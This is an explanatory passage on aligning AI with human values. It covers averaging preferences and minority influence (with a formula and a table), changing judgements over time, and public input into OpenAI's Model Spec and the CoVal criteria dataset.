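Once people have agreed on a standard, developers have to check that the system can apply it. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that applying a standard is different from matching people's judgements. A model could reproduce the Norwegian students' split between fairness ideals without being able to work out what any of them requires. Another could correctly derive and explain the liberal egalitarian division of 667 and 333 kroner while disagreeing with most of the students. Kierans and colleagues find that most tests of moral reasoning in AI measure only how well a model matches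 people's judgements. Better tests of reasoning would show whether a system follows a principle, but they would not show whether that principle is the right one.

### Does averaging silence minorities?

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, uses 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine users to build a system that could decide the same kind of dilemma. The system estimates each person's weights and averages them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) argue in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging gives minorities less than their share of influence, even if everyone answers honestly.

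They imagine a population of two groups whose members agree among themselves. The majority's weights form a vector $\theta_A$ and the minority's form a vector $\theta_D$, both of length one. If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the car's weights point in the direction of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_D$$

Let $\psi$ be the angle between the two groups' vectors. If options are equally likely to differ in any direction, the groups disagree about a share $\psi/180°$ of decisions. The minority gets its way in this share of the disputed ones:

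$$\frac{1}{\psi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sin\psi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\psi}\right)$$

The table applies this to a minority of 30%.

| Decisions on which the groups disagree | Disputed decisions that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One-third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Two-thirds | 21% |
| Five-sixths | 13% |
| All | 0% |

The minority therefore gets its way least often when its views differ most from the majority's. If the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, the minority's weights cancel out part of the majority's but can't reverse them, so every decision follows the majority's view.

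People could also misreport their values. If the minority exaggerates to pull the average towards its own view, the majority can always exaggerate the other way just enough to restore its true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed decision. With a minority of 30%, such a point exists if the groups disagree about fewer than roughly 86% of decisions. Otherwise, one group always has a reason to change its report.

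The result about misreporting assumes that people know how large the groups are and which way the average leans. Visitors to an online game probably didn't know this, and had little reason to lie. The result about honest answers is more worrying because it doesn't depend on either assumption, although real groups are never as uniform as these.

A supporter of averaging can reply that some alternatives are worse for the minority. This majority would win every dispute if people voted on each dilemma separately, or if the car used the median weight for each feature. *Random dictatorship*, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random, would give the minority its way 30% of the time on average, and nobody would have a reason to misreport their preferences. But it ignores everyone who isn't drawn, and Feffer and colleagues concede that it may be unsuitable for very important decisions.

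The supporter could also question whether a minority should win disputes in proportion to its size. If 30% of people wanted cars to spare members of their own race first, they should win none. Counting the disputes a group wins also doesn't measure how much it loses in the others, and the size of that loss mattered most for the poorer students who never heard about the Pell Grant. Feffer and colleagues recommend combining votes with discussion, which could at least let a minority explain what it stands to lose.

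### Which judgements count when a person changes?

Nadia, the invented participant in the kidney study, ended up with a simpler rule than she began with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person whose preferences have changed. Developers have to decide which of her judgements to use.

Averaging all of a rater's answers is sensible if her standards stayed the same and her answers varied only because of noise, since no answer then deserves priority. But if her standards changed, an average of her early and late answers could represent a view she never held.

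When she gave her first answers, she wasn't yet tired and no AI system had influenced her, but she had also thought about the question least. Using her latest answers respects her right to change her mind. However, she may have been tired when she gave them, or may have adapted to the system itself. If a program pays Ben less every month, he may come to see that as normal, and his approval would then be poor evidence that the program is fair.

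That leaves the judgements she would make after careful thought, which are close to Rawls's considered judgements. They seem the best choice in principle, because they are the ones she could defend. But somebody has to decide what counts as careful thought, and a developer could use that power to dismiss answers it dislikes. Most of the reversals in the study of moral dilemmas seemed to be noise, so developers shouldn't assume that a new answer is more thoughtful.

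A reasonable compromise would be to let Nadia rest, then show her the earlier and later answers and ask which she stands by and why. Her latest answer would probably be enough for a decision that is easy to undo, but a hospital writing a rule for allocating kidneys should ask again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than to match its user's preferences, and a good assistant that noticed such a change would probably ask about it.

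### Written rules and public input

In practice, developers use both ratings and written guidance on how their systems should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe one method, Constitutional AI, which uses a short list of principles drawn partly from the UN's declaration of human rights. They found only one attempt to involve the public in writing such a list, and it included only US citizens.

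OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a document that contains hard rules users can't override, mostly to prevent serious harm, and defaults they can change. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from many departments approve the final text. The company expects to need the document even when its models are much more capable, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade values off against each other.

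OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec with public opinion, using a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. All could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. The prompts covered parts of the February 2025 version, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents as strengthening the company's commitments to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom.

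An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences. The model could partly have been predicting what people like instead of applying the Spec.

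OpenAI's researchers and an automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or politician. Both versions forbid manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a person or group.

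OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same decisions and points out that the company, not the public, still has the final say.

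OpenAI had a reasonable case for overruling participants on political content. Participants had judged responses one at a time, and someone who accepts a single tailored message may still object to a million of them. Flanigan and Si showed that separate choices can fail to reveal priorities like this, which span many cases. But OpenAI could have asked participants about the policy as a whole. It acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them, and that a largely automated process may not give the results enough legitimacy.

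*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also shows how a summary can hide disagreement. The researchers published about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. They then made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and they say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views.

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants opposed helping him, even within the law. They favoured stating a clear moral objection, but also a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The short version includes neither the objection nor the tone. It instructs the model to warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only job advertisements.

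In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Scores from the full list of criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of comparisons, and scores from the short list, which drops the conflicting criteria, matched it on 76%. Because the combined ranking had already averaged out minority views, we can't tell from this test whether the short list served people with those views worse.

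Developers don't have to settle every disagreement the same way for everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI system should do by default and what it should do on request, and the defaults in the Model Spec allow for this. But some of their respondents wanted safety restrictions and others rejected them. Personal settings can't resolve that disagreement if the restriction is a hard rule for every user.
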